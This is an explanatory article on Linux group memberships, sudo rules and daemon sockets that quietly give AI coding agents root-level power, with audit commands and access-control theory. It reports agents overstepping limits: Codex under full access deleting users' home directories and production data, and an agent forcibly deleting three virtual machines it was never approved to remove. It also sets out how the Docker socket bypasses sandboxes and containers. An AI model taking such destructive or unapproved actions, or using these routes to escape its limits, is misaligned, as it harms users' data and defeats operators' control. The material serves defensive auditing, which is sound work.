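# Ordinary configurations that amount to root access, and whether AI agents use them

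## What it means for an account to be equivalent to root

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files on a computer to complete a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples built for programming. *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a University of Cambridge guide for the university's software teams, notes that these tools run shell commands as well as suggesting text. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to the machine and may stop to ask for approval. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and chooses the user account it runs under.

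Careful operators choose an account with limited powers, but on Linux an account that looks limited can still take over the whole machine because of a group it belongs to or a rule that seems to cover only one program. Administrators call such an account equivalent to root.

### Users, root and background services

Linux attaches a user number to every file and every running program. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) compares the program's number with the file's owner and then checks the file's permissions for reading, writing and executing. Each file has one set of these permissions for its owner, one for a group and one for everybody else. A group is a named list of users, so an administrator can give several people the same access at once. *Privilege Escalation* (Ostermayer, Possegger and colleagues, 2026), a lecture from Graz University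 of Technology, shows a sample user who belongs to groups called "sudo" and "docker", names that don't look alarming in a list.

Root is user number 0, the administrator account. It can read or change any file regardless of ordinary file permissions, stop any program and create new accounts. But SELinux and AppArmor, two policy systems that Ostermayer and colleagues describe, can restrict even programs running as root, if someone has written a policy to do so.

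Sudo is a program that runs a command as another user, usually root, so people can use root's powers when they need them without working as root all day. A policy file lists who may use sudo and for what. One line of that file, called a sudo rule, might let a user run any command or only a single program.

A daemon is a background service that acts on requests from other programs. The requests travel through a socket, which can be a network address or a special kind of file with an owner and permissions like any other. A daemon acts under its own identity, and many daemons run as root. A user who isn't allowed to change a system file can therefore send a request to a root daemon, which will change the file as root if it accepts the request.

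A container is a set of processes with its own view of the system. Docker, which made containers common, builds them from two kernel features: namespaces, which keep the processes in one container from seeing those in another or on the host, and control groups, which limit their use of memory and processor time. All containers on a host share its kernel, whereas a virtual machine runs its own. The Linux kernel also divides root's authority into separate powers called capabilities. Docker withholds most of these by default, so root inside an ordinary container has far less power than root on the host.

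### Whose permissions the agent has

The operating system does not distinguish a command chosen by a model from one typed by a person. The harness is an ordinary program that runs as the user who started it, and the commands it launches start with the same user ID and groups. If a developer starts an agent from their own terminal, the agent has every grant the developer has (a grant is a single permission, such as a group membership, a sudo rule or write access to a file). That includes grants the developer received years ago to get an installer to work.

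The vendors' term "full access" can mislead, because it means everything the account can do, which doesn't always include root. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that certain helper programs run "with your full access". *Sandbox*, a documentation page for OpenAI's Codex, uses "full access" for a combination of two settings: one removes the limits on files and network, and the other stops Codex from ever pausing for approval. Full access may allow very little on a tightly restricted account, but on an account with a route to root it includes root, whether or not the operator intended that.

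### Root-equivalence

A grant is root-equivalent if it lets its holder obtain root's powers through features working as designed. A privilege path is the chain of one or more grants that leads from the agent's account to root.

Control of the Docker daemon is the usual example of root equivalence. The daemon normally runs as root and can share a host directory, or even the host's entire filesystem, with a container without limiting what the container may do there. Docker therefore warns that "only trusted users should be allowed to control your Docker daemon."

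Software updates don't remove root-equivalence the way they remove a flaw. Programmers repair a flaw because the software isn't doing what they intended, but Docker's directory sharing is a feature that people rely on every day, so updates will leave it in place. An operator who relies on prompt patching for security can therefore still be running an agent one step from root.

Root equivalence also differs from a stolen password, which lets a thief act as somebody else until the password is changed. An agent on a root-equivalent account uses only its own permissions, under its own name, without breaking in.

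The comparison with full sudo is less clear-cut, because a sudo rule that allows every command as root fully meets the definition above and gives the same powers. The difference is in what the operator knows. An operator who writes that rule knows they are creating an administrator, while one who adds a user to the docker group is, as far as they can tell, only letting that user run containers. A colleague who later reviews the sudo policy to see who the administrators are won't find the user who was added to the docker group.

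### Three layers of restriction

Operators restrict agents in three places, and much of the confusion about what an agent can do comes from assuming that one of them enforces a limit that only another enforces.

In Claude Code, the harness's approval rules can allow an action, require it to ask first, or deny the action. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. Anthropic points out that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, so an instruction in the prompt changes what the model attempts but not what it is allowed to do. However, a rule about shell commands matches the text of the command, so it may not match the same program started in a slightly different form. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The University of Vermont's guide for staff and students adds that an agent can reach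 the same files through the harness's built-in file tools or through shell commands and whatever those start. A control on the built-in tools does not automatically cover access through the shell.

Underneath is the operating system, where the kernel applies the checks on users, groups and files. The sandboxes that come with Claude Code and Codex belong to this layer too, since the operating system enforces them around each command and around everything the command starts. A UT Austin lecture puts the division of labour well: permissions decide when Claude asks, and the sandbox decides "what a subprocess can touch". By default a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write to the project directory and a temporary directory, and to little else. But the defaults on whether there is a sandbox at all differ between the two products. Codex applies one in its default mode. Claude Code leaves it off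 until the user turns it on, and if a missing component keeps the sandbox from starting, Anthropic's default is to run the commands without it. (A setting makes the program exit instead.)

The outermost layer is a container or virtual machine around the whole agent. Anthropic describes a range of these environments, from a light sandbox around each command to a fully separate virtual machine. If the outer layer is strong, root access inside it can be fairly harmless. In Docker's Sandboxes product, the agent has sudo and full control inside a small virtual machine, and Docker relies on the machine's boundary to keep the agent from anything on the host that the user has not shared. The project directory is normally shared, and a direct share is writable, so the agent can still ruin the project it is working on.

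It is sometimes sensible to turn off an inner layer of isolation when an outer one is enough. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends this when a container blocks Codex's own sandbox. Codex then runs with full access inside the container, which provides the only isolation.

An agent can sometimes get around a limit that is still being enforced. Suppose an operator turns on the sandbox, so that the agent's commands can write only inside the project directory. The project's tests fail because they need containers, so the operator adds the Docker socket to the list of sockets that sandboxed commands may use. The kernel still applies the write limit to every process the agent starts. But the Docker daemon was already running as root outside the sandbox, so the limit doesn't apply to it, and it now takes requests from inside. The daemon can reach any file on the host, so the agent can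 too. Anthropic has used the Docker socket as its example of a setting that opens a way around the sandbox.

Access to the Docker daemon also defeats the outer layer of protection, the container. Docker's *Advanced configurations*, a page on running agents in containers, describes an option that passes the host's Docker socket into the agent's container, and cautions that the daemon "has root-level privileges on your system". An approval rule in the harness might catch the agent's request to the daemon, but not if the operator, tired of prompts, has approved all Docker commands in advance. Each of these choices is ordinary and has a good local reason. An operator who checks the layers one at a time will find them all switched on, even though together they no longer keep the agent from root access.

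### Damage without ill intent

Accounts equivalent to root would be a concern even without attackers or models with hidden aims, because mistakes can also do harm. A well-documented case occurred in the summer of 2026.

Shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July, users began to report deleted files. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), the investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on his Mac, and the software engineer Bruno Lemos lost a production database. On 16 July Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quoted an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex. Sottiaux said OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when users had enabled full-access mode and ran Codex with no sandbox and no automatic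 review, a feature in which a second model judges risky requests. The model tried to point HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's personal directory, at a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Presumably the new value did not carry over to the cleanup command, though Sottiaux did not describe that step.

According to Slashdot, Sottiaux also said that such incidents are extremely rare. That may well be right, but it is the company's own judgement and came without a rate. The pattern he describes fits how the product works. OpenAI's automatic reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, and under full access, as OpenAI defines it, Codex never asks for approval. Turning on full access therefore removes the sandbox and leaves the reviewer nothing to check. By 20 August OpenAI had changed Codex so that a deletion command verifies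 its target before it runs, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which credits the news site The Decoder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a very similar loss with another company's model and attributes it to a collision between variables.

Linux permissions would have done nothing to prevent these losses. A user owns their home directory, so the agent had every right to empty it. What permissions do is set an outer edge. An ordinary account that sets out to delete everything it can reach will destroy its own files and leave behind the operating system, other users' files and any backups that belong to root. Root has no such edge. Had the agent been running as root, exactly the same slip would have emptied root's own home directory, which on many machines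 holds little of value, so root does not make every mistake worse. It makes the worst mistakes much worse. A wrong path or an empty variable can take in the whole disk, together with the backups and logs that someone would need to put things right. (Lemos's database is another matter again, since access to a database usually depends on its own credentials.)

Root access also removes the permission errors that can alert a user to a mistake. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking Codex to clear unneeded files from a project. Codex instead began working through the entire C: drive, which the user noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared. Windows has a different permission system, but there too an account that may delete anything produces no such errors. *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*,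 a complaint lasertiger filed with the Codex project, reports larger damage by an agent on a Linux server. Systemd is the program that starts and supervises the machine's other services. An ordinary account can't normally harm it, so that agent very likely had root's powers in some form.

On an account that is only equivalent to root, plain deletion commands stop where any ordinary user's would. An accident reaches further only if the agent is using the root-equivalent grant at the time, for example to clean up containers that have host directories attached. The danger therefore depends largely on what an agent does after it is denied permission. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* recounts a warning in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 that the model may look for alternatives and take destructive actions when it should have asked the user, and more so when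 its instructions urge it to be persistent. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* summarises an internal case in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, picked three others without asking, and forcibly deleted the workspaces on them. For an agent that behaves this way, a "permission denied" message on a root-equivalent account is a weaker barrier than it looks, because the account already has a way past it.

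## Working out what the agent's account can reach

An operator can check whether an agent's account can gain root access by listing the grants the agent's process holds and working out what access each one gives. A few standard commands produce the list, but interpreting it takes more thought because a grant that looks harmless may give access to a second account that holds a dangerous one.

### Listing the grants

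The commands should run in the agent's own session, through the agent's shell tool, and the operator should read the raw output rather than the model's summary. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a process passes its groups on to the commands it starts and keeps the same groups when it switches to running a different program. A terminal opened this morning may therefore have different groups from an agent that has been running since last week. If the harness sandboxes each command, checks run through the agent's shell tool also reflect the sandbox's restrictions.

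| What to inspect | Commands |
|---|---|
| User and groups | `id`, then `id NAME` with the account's name |
| Sudo policy | `sudo -n -l` |
| Sockets | `find /run -type s -writable` and `ss -ltn` |
| Linux capabilities of the process | `cat /proc/$$/status` |
| Programs that carry extra powers | `find / -xdev -type f -perm -4000` and `getcap -r /` |
| Writable files outside the project | `find /etc /opt /srv /usr/local -writable ! -type l` |

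`id` prints the identity of the running process unless it is given an account name, in which case it looks that account up in the user database, so the two results can differ, according to GNU's *id*. If a group appears only in the process's list, an administrator has usually removed the account from the group but the process still holds it. Docker warns in its instructions for removing a user from the docker group that opening a new terminal isn't enough, and that the user has to sign out completely and sign back in. Background processes keep the group until they exit. An agent on a server can easily run for weeks, so an operator who removes it from a group also needs to restart it.

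Neither list shows a group that the user can enter on demand. Docker describes a setup in which the user stays out of the docker group and types a group password to open a shell with that group's access. In every other shell, `id` doesn't list the docker group. But malicious code running as the same user can alter scripts or shell settings that the user later uses in the privileged shell, and Docker says the password is not a security boundary against such code.

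The sudo listing is easy to misread. With the `-n` option, sudo fails instead of prompting for a password, and the whole output may be "a password is required". Bradshaw (2014), in *sudo -l semantics*, a post to sudo's mailing list, points out that this response reveals nothing about the policy. Sudo can demand a password even from an account with no rights at all, so the operator has to repeat the listing and type the password. It's best to do that in a separate terminal, because sudo can remember a successful authentication for a while and the agent shouldn't be able to use it.

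Reading the policy file isn't enough, because Sudo's manual notes that the rules may come from LDAP, a directory that many machines share over the network. An ordinary account also can't normally see another user's rules. In Sudo's *The list pseudo-command* (2023), a test user without privileges tries to list another user's rights and sudo refuses. The agent's session therefore can't show what another account may do through sudo, so an administrator has to look that up.

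Linux man-pages' *UNIX(7)* states that a program needs write permission on a stream socket, the kind most daemons use, to connect to it. Permissions on the directory containing the socket matter too. The `find` command searches only `/run`, where most daemons put their sockets, so it misses any elsewhere. It also misses daemons that listen on a network address, which has no file permissions, so `ss` lists those separately. Even if the agent can connect, a daemon may check who is calling and refuse, and many of the results will be harmless services such as the system log. The operator therefore also needs to know which account each daemon runs under and what it will do on request.

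The `CapEff` line in the process's status file gives the Linux capabilities in force as a hexadecimal number, with all zeros meaning none. In a container that has its own user numbering, a full set may apply only inside the container. If the `NoNewPrivs` line in the same file is 1, as some sandboxes set it, the process cannot gain privileges by running sudo or any other program. Like the sandbox's write limit, this setting does not restrict the Docker daemon.

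A set-user-ID program runs with the powers of its owner instead of those of the person who starts it. The program for changing one's own password works this way because it must write to a file that only root may change. Every ordinary Linux system has several such programs, so the ones to check are those that did not come with the distribution. Farmer and Spafford (1990), in *The Cops Security Checker System*, recommend running the search as root, since ordinary users can't look into every directory. A search from the agent's own account can miss programs the agent could run, because some directories let an account run a program whose name it knows but don't let it list what is there. The `-xdev` option of `find` keeps the search on one filesystem, so other filesystems need their own search.

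The last row of the table is the hardest. `find` can show which files the agent is able to change, but permissions don't record who will run them. For that the operator has to start from the other end and read the scheduled jobs, the service definitions and the scripts that other accounts use. Directories count as much as files. On Unix, as Baldwin (1987), in *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security*, explains, anyone who can write to a directory can delete a file there and create another in its place, even without permission to write to the file itself. (Shared temporary directories have a setting that prevents this.)

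The search in the table leaves out the project directory because the agent has to write there to do its job, but that is probably where the trouble will be. Projects contain build scripts and test settings that a developer or a build server later uses under another account. If the agent runs as the developer, it can also edit the developer's shell start-up files, which take effect the next time the developer opens a terminal and perhaps uses sudo there.

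### From a list to a path

Judging the list means drawing a point for every account and service on the machine, and an arrow from one point to another if the first can act as the second or change what the second runs. An account in the docker group has an arrow to the Docker daemon, because the daemon carries out group members' requests with its own powers. An account that can write to a script has an arrow to whichever account runs that script. The agent's account is root-equivalent if a chain of arrows of any length leads from it to root.

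An operator can find the chains mechanically by marking the agent, marking everything its arrows reach, and repeating from each new point until nothing new turns up. Deciding which arrows to draw is harder. A sudo rule for a single program is an arrow to root only if the program lets its user do more than the rule was meant to allow, and most set-user-ID programs are designed to give callers no such freedom. An operator who can't tell should draw the arrow provisionally and read the vendor's documentation.

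Suppose the agent belongs to the docker group on a machine where the Docker daemon runs as root. It can also edit a build script. A second account, the build account, runs that script every night and belongs to the docker group too, because the builds need containers. Two paths lead to root:

- agent → Docker daemon → root
- agent → build account → Docker daemon → root

The operator runs `id`, sees the docker group and removes the agent from it. Once the agent has restarted, the direct path is gone, but the longer one remains. Whatever the agent writes into the script will run that night with the build account's groups, and that account can still direct the daemon. The agent's own account now looks fine because `id` no longer lists the docker group, the socket isn't writable, and the script is one of many project files the agent is supposed to edit. Even a careless clean-up line in the script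 would run with access to the daemon.

Making the script read-only for the agent would cut the longer path but leave the direct one. Both paths depend on the arrow from the daemon to root. Rootless mode runs the daemon as an ordinary user, which replaces that arrow with one to that user and cuts both paths. But if that user has full sudo rights without a password, the agent can still reach root with one more step, so the operator should redraw the graph after any repair.

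### When a procedure can decide the question

In the 1970s, computer scientists asked whether a program could always settle this kind of question. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) describe a system's permissions as a table, called an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, because one subject may hold rights over another. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks certain cells for certain rights and, if they are present, performs a list of simple operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object.

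The safety question is whether some sequence of commands, run from a given starting table, can add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted subjects from the table first. Otherwise every system would count as unsafe, because an administrator could grant the right, even if they never would.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof constructs a set of permissions that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols along an endless tape. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one to keep the cells in order. A right that a subject holds over itself records the symbol in its cell, and another such right marks the machine's position and state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, which creates a new subject when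 the machine moves onto fresh tape. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can predict that for every machine, none can decide safety for every system.

This is less of an obstacle for an operator than it sounds. The proof rules out a single procedure that works for every conceivable system, but Harrison and colleagues stress that safety may still be decidable for particular systems or whole classes of them. The proof relies on unlimited creation to supply the endless tape. If the commands can't create anything, safety is decidable, although the worst cases probably take exponential time.

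They also found a decidable class in which creation is allowed but each command performs only one operation. Their argument is that commands test for the presence of rights and never for their absence, so a shortest route to a leak needs no deletions and at most one creation. With *g* kinds of right, |S₀| subjects and |O₀| objects at the start, they put the number of commands before the leak at no more than

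*g*(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1,

and a program can try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the original analysis of how hard this class is. It had wrongly assumed that rights can be treated as if they only accumulate. They supplied a corrected proof, so the class remains decidable, though the printed bound deserves some caution. Harrison and colleagues themselves thought the class too restricted to be of much use. Even their simplified model of Unix falls outside it, because creating a file also makes someone its owner, which is two operations.

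Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* argues that the general result does not apply to all systems in which owners decide who may use their files, as they do on Linux. It calls the belief that the result does apply to them all a myth, and gives an algorithm for one established system of this kind, the Graham-Denning scheme. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the size of its input.

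The take-grant model fixes the commands in advance, which makes the question much faster to answer. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented it in 1976, the same year as the undecidability proof, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. Lipton and Snyder published *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* in 1977. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) sets out the model's four rules. The model represents permissions as labelled arrows in a graph. A subject with the "take" right over another point can copy any right that point holds, and a subject with the "grant" right can pass on any right of its own. The other two rules let a subject create a point or remove a right.

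Deciding whether one point can ever obtain a given right over another then takes time proportional to the number of points and arrows. The test assumes that every user cooperates fully. Even users who mean well can cooperate without intending to, as the build account in the example does when it helps the agent by doing its nightly job. Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which nobody who already holds the right may hand it over, though they may still help in other ways because someone could trick them into it.

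Take-grant's rules are too permissive. Real systems constantly forbid users from passing on some rights while allowing others, but the model has no way to do this. Dacier and Deswarte's *Privilege Graph* (1994) overstated the problem by saying that a user can hand over all of their rights or none, since Snyder's version lets the giver choose a subset. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a Purdue thesis, concluded that the model can find weaknesses in existing systems only with suitable extensions.

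### Checkers that follow paths

Baldwin applied path-finding to real Unix machines at MIT with a checker called Kuang. Its rules express facts such as "control of a directory gives control of the files in it". Kuang starts from a target, normally root, and works backwards through four kinds of goal: acquiring an account's privileges, controlling a process, writing to a file and replacing a file.

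The rules fall into the simple class that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman treated separately. Each adds at most one entry to the table, and none adds a row or column, because Baldwin treats a replacement file as a change to the old one. The table therefore has a limited number of cells to fill, so the search must end. On 1987 hardware, it took about 15 seconds for a machine with 100 users and 10 groups, and about 40 seconds for one with 1,100 users and 30 groups.

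Following single chains is enough because no rule requires more than one privilege to start from, so two accounts working together can't reach anything that neither could reach alone. Baldwin noted that Unix doesn't guarantee this, and that someone could easily write a trusted program that only a person with control of two separate files could subvert. Operators may well meet such cases today, for example when a release needs approval from two accounts. An ordinary path search will either miss a step that depends on both accounts or overstate what one account can do alone.

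Baldwin ran Kuang on about 30 computers. The first run almost always found a hole that let every user become root. On three machines whose staff were trying to keep them secure, new holes appeared at about two a month. Those figures come from one university in the 1980s and can't be used to estimate the rate on present-day servers, but the way the holes arose is familiar. One path to root went through three people's accounts. The first person let anyone write to her home directory, and she belonged to a group that could change the second person's programs. He belonged to a group that could change one of the third person's programs. The third person had operator privileges, which were usually enough to become root. A reviewer who looked only at the third person's account would have seen a program shared with friends, but not that the path to it started from a home directory anyone could write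 to.

Farmer and Spafford included Kuang in COPS, a free collection of about a dozen checking programs for Unix. Most of the others test single facts, such as whether any user can write to the files that the system runs at start-up or on a schedule. More than half of the systems that Farmer and Spafford tested or heard about had a problem that could let someone gain root access, though they said they did not know how common such problems were at other sites.

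Intruders also used the checkers. Baldwin ran Kuang every Friday morning on one undergraduate machine, and eventually discovered that intruders were running it every Thursday evening. Farmer and Spafford had a few reports of vandals using COPS, although they thought the same holes would have been easy to find without it. They advised administrators to keep the results private. For an operator checking an agent, that means keeping the output out of the project directory, where the agent will read it along with the other files.

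In Dacier and Deswarte's privilege graph, each point is a set of privileges, and an arrow from one set to another means that anyone who can acquire the first can acquire the second. The safety question can then be answered by looking for a path through the graph. The graph also shows which change would break the path, and they suggested weighting each arrow by how easily someone could use it. In the Docker example, the agent can use the direct path immediately but has to wait for the nightly build to use the longer one.

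The method is efficient only when the sets of privileges overlap little and the privileges that people pass on don't also decide whether an arrow exists. If they do, following one arrow can make others appear, and the search takes much more work. This second condition seldom matters to an operator studying a single agent. The agent can use an account it has already reached to loosen the permissions on that account's files, but this gives it no access it didn't already have.

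Current tools don't necessarily trace paths to root. foomo's *Docker Rules*, part of the documentation for a current checker, describes one rule that checks whether the Docker socket is open to everyone and another that checks whether the current user belongs to the docker group. Both are sensible, and the second would catch the agent at the start of the worked example. Once the operator removes the agent from the group, both rules pass even though the path through the build script is still open.

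An operator can confirm a path that a checker reports by inspecting each arrow, but an empty report is weaker evidence. Baldwin wrote that it means there are no such holes only to the extent that the checker's model of the system is accurate and complete. Kuang's model left out software bugs and badly chosen passwords, and it had no rule for extra set-user-ID programs that an intruder might have left behind. A modern checker running as the agent also can't read other accounts' sudo rules. An empty report therefore shows at most that no path existed among the kinds of arrow the checker has rules for, in the configuration it could read, at the time it ran. Running the checker as root lets it read more, but somebody still has to write the missing rules.

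## Group memberships that give control of the machine

### The docker group

In the worked example, one arrow ran from the docker group to the Docker daemon and another from the daemon to root. The first exists because the daemon takes commands through a socket owned by root and, when it starts, opens that socket to members of the docker group, according to Docker's installation instructions.

Members of the docker group can control the machine because Docker lets them share the host's directories with a container. According to Docker, a container that receives the host's whole filesystem can alter it "without any restriction". That includes the files that determine who is an administrator. Docker's instructions therefore warn that the group "grants root-level privileges to the user".

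The limits that Docker places on containers by default don't help here. They protect the host from a program inside a container, but a member of the docker group is outside, choosing the settings with which each container starts. Members can add Linux capabilities to a container as well as remove them. In a standard installation the only check is whether the caller may open the socket. Docker chose this arrangement early on: the daemon used to listen on a local network address, where a hostile web page could trick the user's browser into sending it requests, and version 0.5.2 replaced that address with a socket file so that ordinary Unix permissions could keep callers out. (Rootless mode is the main exception to all of this.)

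People join the `docker` group so they don't have to type `sudo` before every `docker` command. Docker's instructions offer membership for this purpose.

Joining the docker group gives little extra power to a developer who administers their own laptop, because they can already become root by typing their password. But an agent running under the developer's account normally doesn't know that password, so it may be unable to use the developer's full sudo rights unless a sudo rule waives the password or a recent authentication is still valid. The Docker socket doesn't require a password, so the developer's group membership gives the agent root. Docker points out that permanent membership opens the socket to every process in the login session.

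The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes configuration checklists called benchmarks, says in its Docker benchmark that only trusted users should control the Docker daemon. Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon* reproduces the rule in an audit file that Tenable has since marked as superseded. Under the rule, administrators should remove untrusted users from the docker group and avoid sharing sensitive host directories with containers. According to the rule, ordinary users then lose the right to build and run containers.

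The rule is sound, but an auditor can easily misapply it when an agent works under a developer's name. The auditor sees a developer whom everyone trusts on the member list and approves the entry. The agent has the same access, and quite possibly nobody has asked whether they would trust it with root.

### Other groups on developer machines

Several other groups have similar power, and most of them have equally mild names.

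| Group | What it is for | What members can do | Full root? | How accounts get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `docker` | Running containers without sudo | Direct a daemon that runs as root | Yes | By hand, following Docker's instructions |
| `sudo` | Administering Debian and Ubuntu | Run any command as any user | Yes, normally with a password | Ubuntu adds administrators' accounts |
| `wheel` | Administering many other distributions | Whatever the sudo policy allows the group | Usually | The installer or an administrator |
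| `lxd` | Managing LXD containers and virtual machines | Direct a daemon that runs as root | Yes | An administrator, or whoever prepared the system image |
| `incus-admin` | Managing Incus, a relative of LXD | Direct a daemon that runs as root | Yes | By hand |
| `libvirt` | Managing virtual machines | Direct a daemon that runs as root | Yes | Ubuntu's package adds members of `sudo`; otherwise by hand |
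| `disk` | Direct access to disks | Read and write disks underneath the file permissions | Very nearly | By hand |
| `shadow` | Letting certain programs check passwords | Read the stored password hashes | No, though it can lead there | By hand; the group is meant for programs |
| `staff` | Installing local software on Debian | Write to `/usr/local` | Effectively, on older installations | By hand |

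`getent group NAME` lists a group's members but omits accounts that have it as their primary group. `id USER` shows both primary and supplementary groups, so it is the better check for a particular account.

#### sudo and wheel

Members of the `sudo` group may run any command as any user, according to *Users and Groups in the Debian System* (Hess, Watson and Mandelberg), which explains Debian's standard list of groups. They can use sudo or pkexec, a separate program for the same purpose that works for them even if sudo isn't installed. Uninstalling sudo therefore doesn't remove their root access, and a listing of the sudo policy doesn't show what pkexec will allow. Both programs require members to give their own password, according to the Debian Wiki, which advises that only administrators should belong to the group.

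The name `wheel` is less reliable, and the sudo listing is better evidence of what the group's members can do. systemd's list of standard groups describes `wheel` as the administrator group that can do more than normal users, and `adm` as the one that can see more, but creating a group doesn't give it any power. On Fedora and related distributions, the sudo policy normally lets `wheel` run any command. Debian doesn't create the group by default, and an administrator who adds it there may only want to restrict who can use `su`, another command for switching user.

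#### lxd and incus-admin

LXD is Canonical's manager for containers and virtual machines. Canonical's *Security* states that the daemon runs as root and that every member of the `lxd` group has full access to it. Members can attach the host's directories and devices to any container and change any container's security settings, so Canonical advises giving access only to people "who you'd trust with root access to your system". By default, LXD makes root inside a container an unprivileged user on the host, which helps protect the host from the container's contents, but a member of the group can turn this off.

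In the forum thread *Controlling access to LXD operations*, an administrator running Ubuntu 18.04 was worried to find that any user could run any LXD command by default, including those that delete containers. Someone replied that access was all or nothing, which was why LXD reserved the socket for a group of trusted users.

LXD now also has a restricted form of access, but an operator can easily believe it is in force when it isn't. Canonical's *How to harden security for LXD* explains that the settings for full and restricted access both name the `lxd` group by default, so everyone in the group gets full access. The administrator has to create a second group and assign the restricted access to it.

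Incus, which began as a copy of LXD's code, assigns restricted and full access to separate groups from the start. According to Incus' *Authorization*, members of `incus` can work only in a single project tied to their own account, while members of `incus-admin` have full access. Incus' *About security* describes full access in nearly the same terms as Canonical does, including access to the host's devices and filesystems. Debian's notes for its Incus package recommend `incus` for the vast majority of uses and reserve `incus-admin` for users the administrator would trust with root on the host. The Debian Wiki's entry for `incus-admin`, however, mentions only that members can use the `incus` command.

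#### libvirt

Libvirt is a service for managing virtual machines, and its daemon can run in system mode or session mode. In system mode the daemon runs as root, and a connection that can make changes typically carries privileges that the libvirt project describes as "equivalent to having a root shell". Members of the `libvirt` group get this kind of connection. System mode also has a read-only socket for programs that only monitor. In session mode the daemon runs as the user who connects, so that user gains no extra privileges.

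By default, libvirt asks for the user's password before it allows such a connection, which libvirt's *Connection authentication* compares to sudo. The group exists to remove that prompt. Cole Robinson, who proposed the change, is quoted in Günther (2015), *[PATCH v3] polkit*, as saying that many people who run their own machines wanted to manage virtual machines without entering a root password, and that at least five blog posts explained ways to do it. As with Docker, removing the prompt also lets the user's other programs gain root access without a password.

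On Ubuntu, installing the system-wide libvirt package automatically adds every member of `sudo` to the `libvirt` group, according to Ubuntu's *Libvirt*, so an account can join without anyone deciding that it should. Launchpad's *sudo group users not added to libvirtd group on install* records that the installation script missed administrators on Ubuntu 12.04 because it looked for members of `admin`, while that release had started putting administrators in `sudo`. The developers later changed the script. Debian's package did not copy members in this way when Ehrhardt compared the two in *make sudo members also a kvm group member (LP*.

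Ehrhardt, a developer at Canonical, proposed that Debian add administrators to another group, `kvm`, because they "are effectively allowed to do so anyway via sudo". The argument is fair for `kvm`, which is nearly harmless, and for people, who know their own passwords. It fails for `libvirt` and an agent, because the agent gets access without the password its user would have had to type. The `libvirt` membership copied from `sudo` also remains if an operator later removes the account from `sudo`, intending to make it an ordinary user.

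According to Debian's *postinst*, an installation script for a libvirt add-on, Debian lets every account open libvirt's socket and relies on polkit, a service that decides who may perform privileged actions, to stop anyone outside the group from managing machines. Ubuntu uses the socket's own permissions instead. On Debian, the search for writable sockets described earlier therefore lists libvirt's socket even for an account that can't manage anything through it, so the operator can learn more from the group list.

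An agent that needs virtual machines can often use session mode instead of joining this group, although Ubuntu cautions that session mode's networking is slow and that other systems can't reach the machines. Administrators can also write narrower rules than the default, which libvirt's *Polkit access control* calls "very coarse grained" because it offers only full access or read-only access.

#### disk, shadow and staff

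Members of the `disk` group can bypass the kernel's file permission checks by reading and writing the disk's raw data. Hess and colleagues call this "mostly equivalent to root access". The "mostly" is fair because disk access doesn't directly let a member stop another user's program, though a member can edit the system files that determine who can. The Debian Wiki advises that users should never belong to the group. Membership is risky even for an agent that has no interest in root, because one misdirected write can ruin a whole partition.

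Membership of `shadow` gives less control. Members can read `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps a hash, or scrambled form, of each user's password. A hash can't simply be reversed, but anyone who has it can test guesses against it without going through the login program. This may lead to root if any administrator has a weak password, but it is impractical if they all have long random ones. Debian intends the group for programs that need to check passwords, so a person's or an agent's account has little reason to be in it.

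Debian's `staff` group lets members install software in `/usr/local` without root privileges. Hess and colleagues consider this "effectively equivalent to root access", because the system looks for programs in `/usr/local` before it looks in `/usr`. If both directories contain a program with the same name, anyone who types that name, including root, runs the one in `/usr/local`. Unlike the Docker route, this one works only if someone else runs the program, much as the build account had to run its nightly script in the earlier example.

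Whether `staff` still has this power depends on the age of the installation. A contributor to Debian's *Bug#484841* (2009) wrote that adding people to the group was roughly the same as giving them root, and proposed either a clearer description or stricter permissions. The question went to Debian's Technical Committee. Under the policy quoted in Debian's *Bug#895136* (2018), `staff` can write to `/usr/local` if the marker file `/etc/staff-group-for-usr-local` exists; otherwise, only root can. According to Vila (2018), in *Changelog*, new installations stopped creating the file in January 2018. The maintainer explains in Debian's *Bug#299007* (2018) that this change followed the committee's decision.

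A contributor to Debian's *Bug#1099124* (2025) knew of nobody who still used `staff` to manage these directories, but that is one person's impression. A server installed before 2018 and upgraded since may well still have the old permissions. Running `ls -ld /usr/local /usr/local/bin` shows who can write there.

#### Groups that are less dangerous than they look

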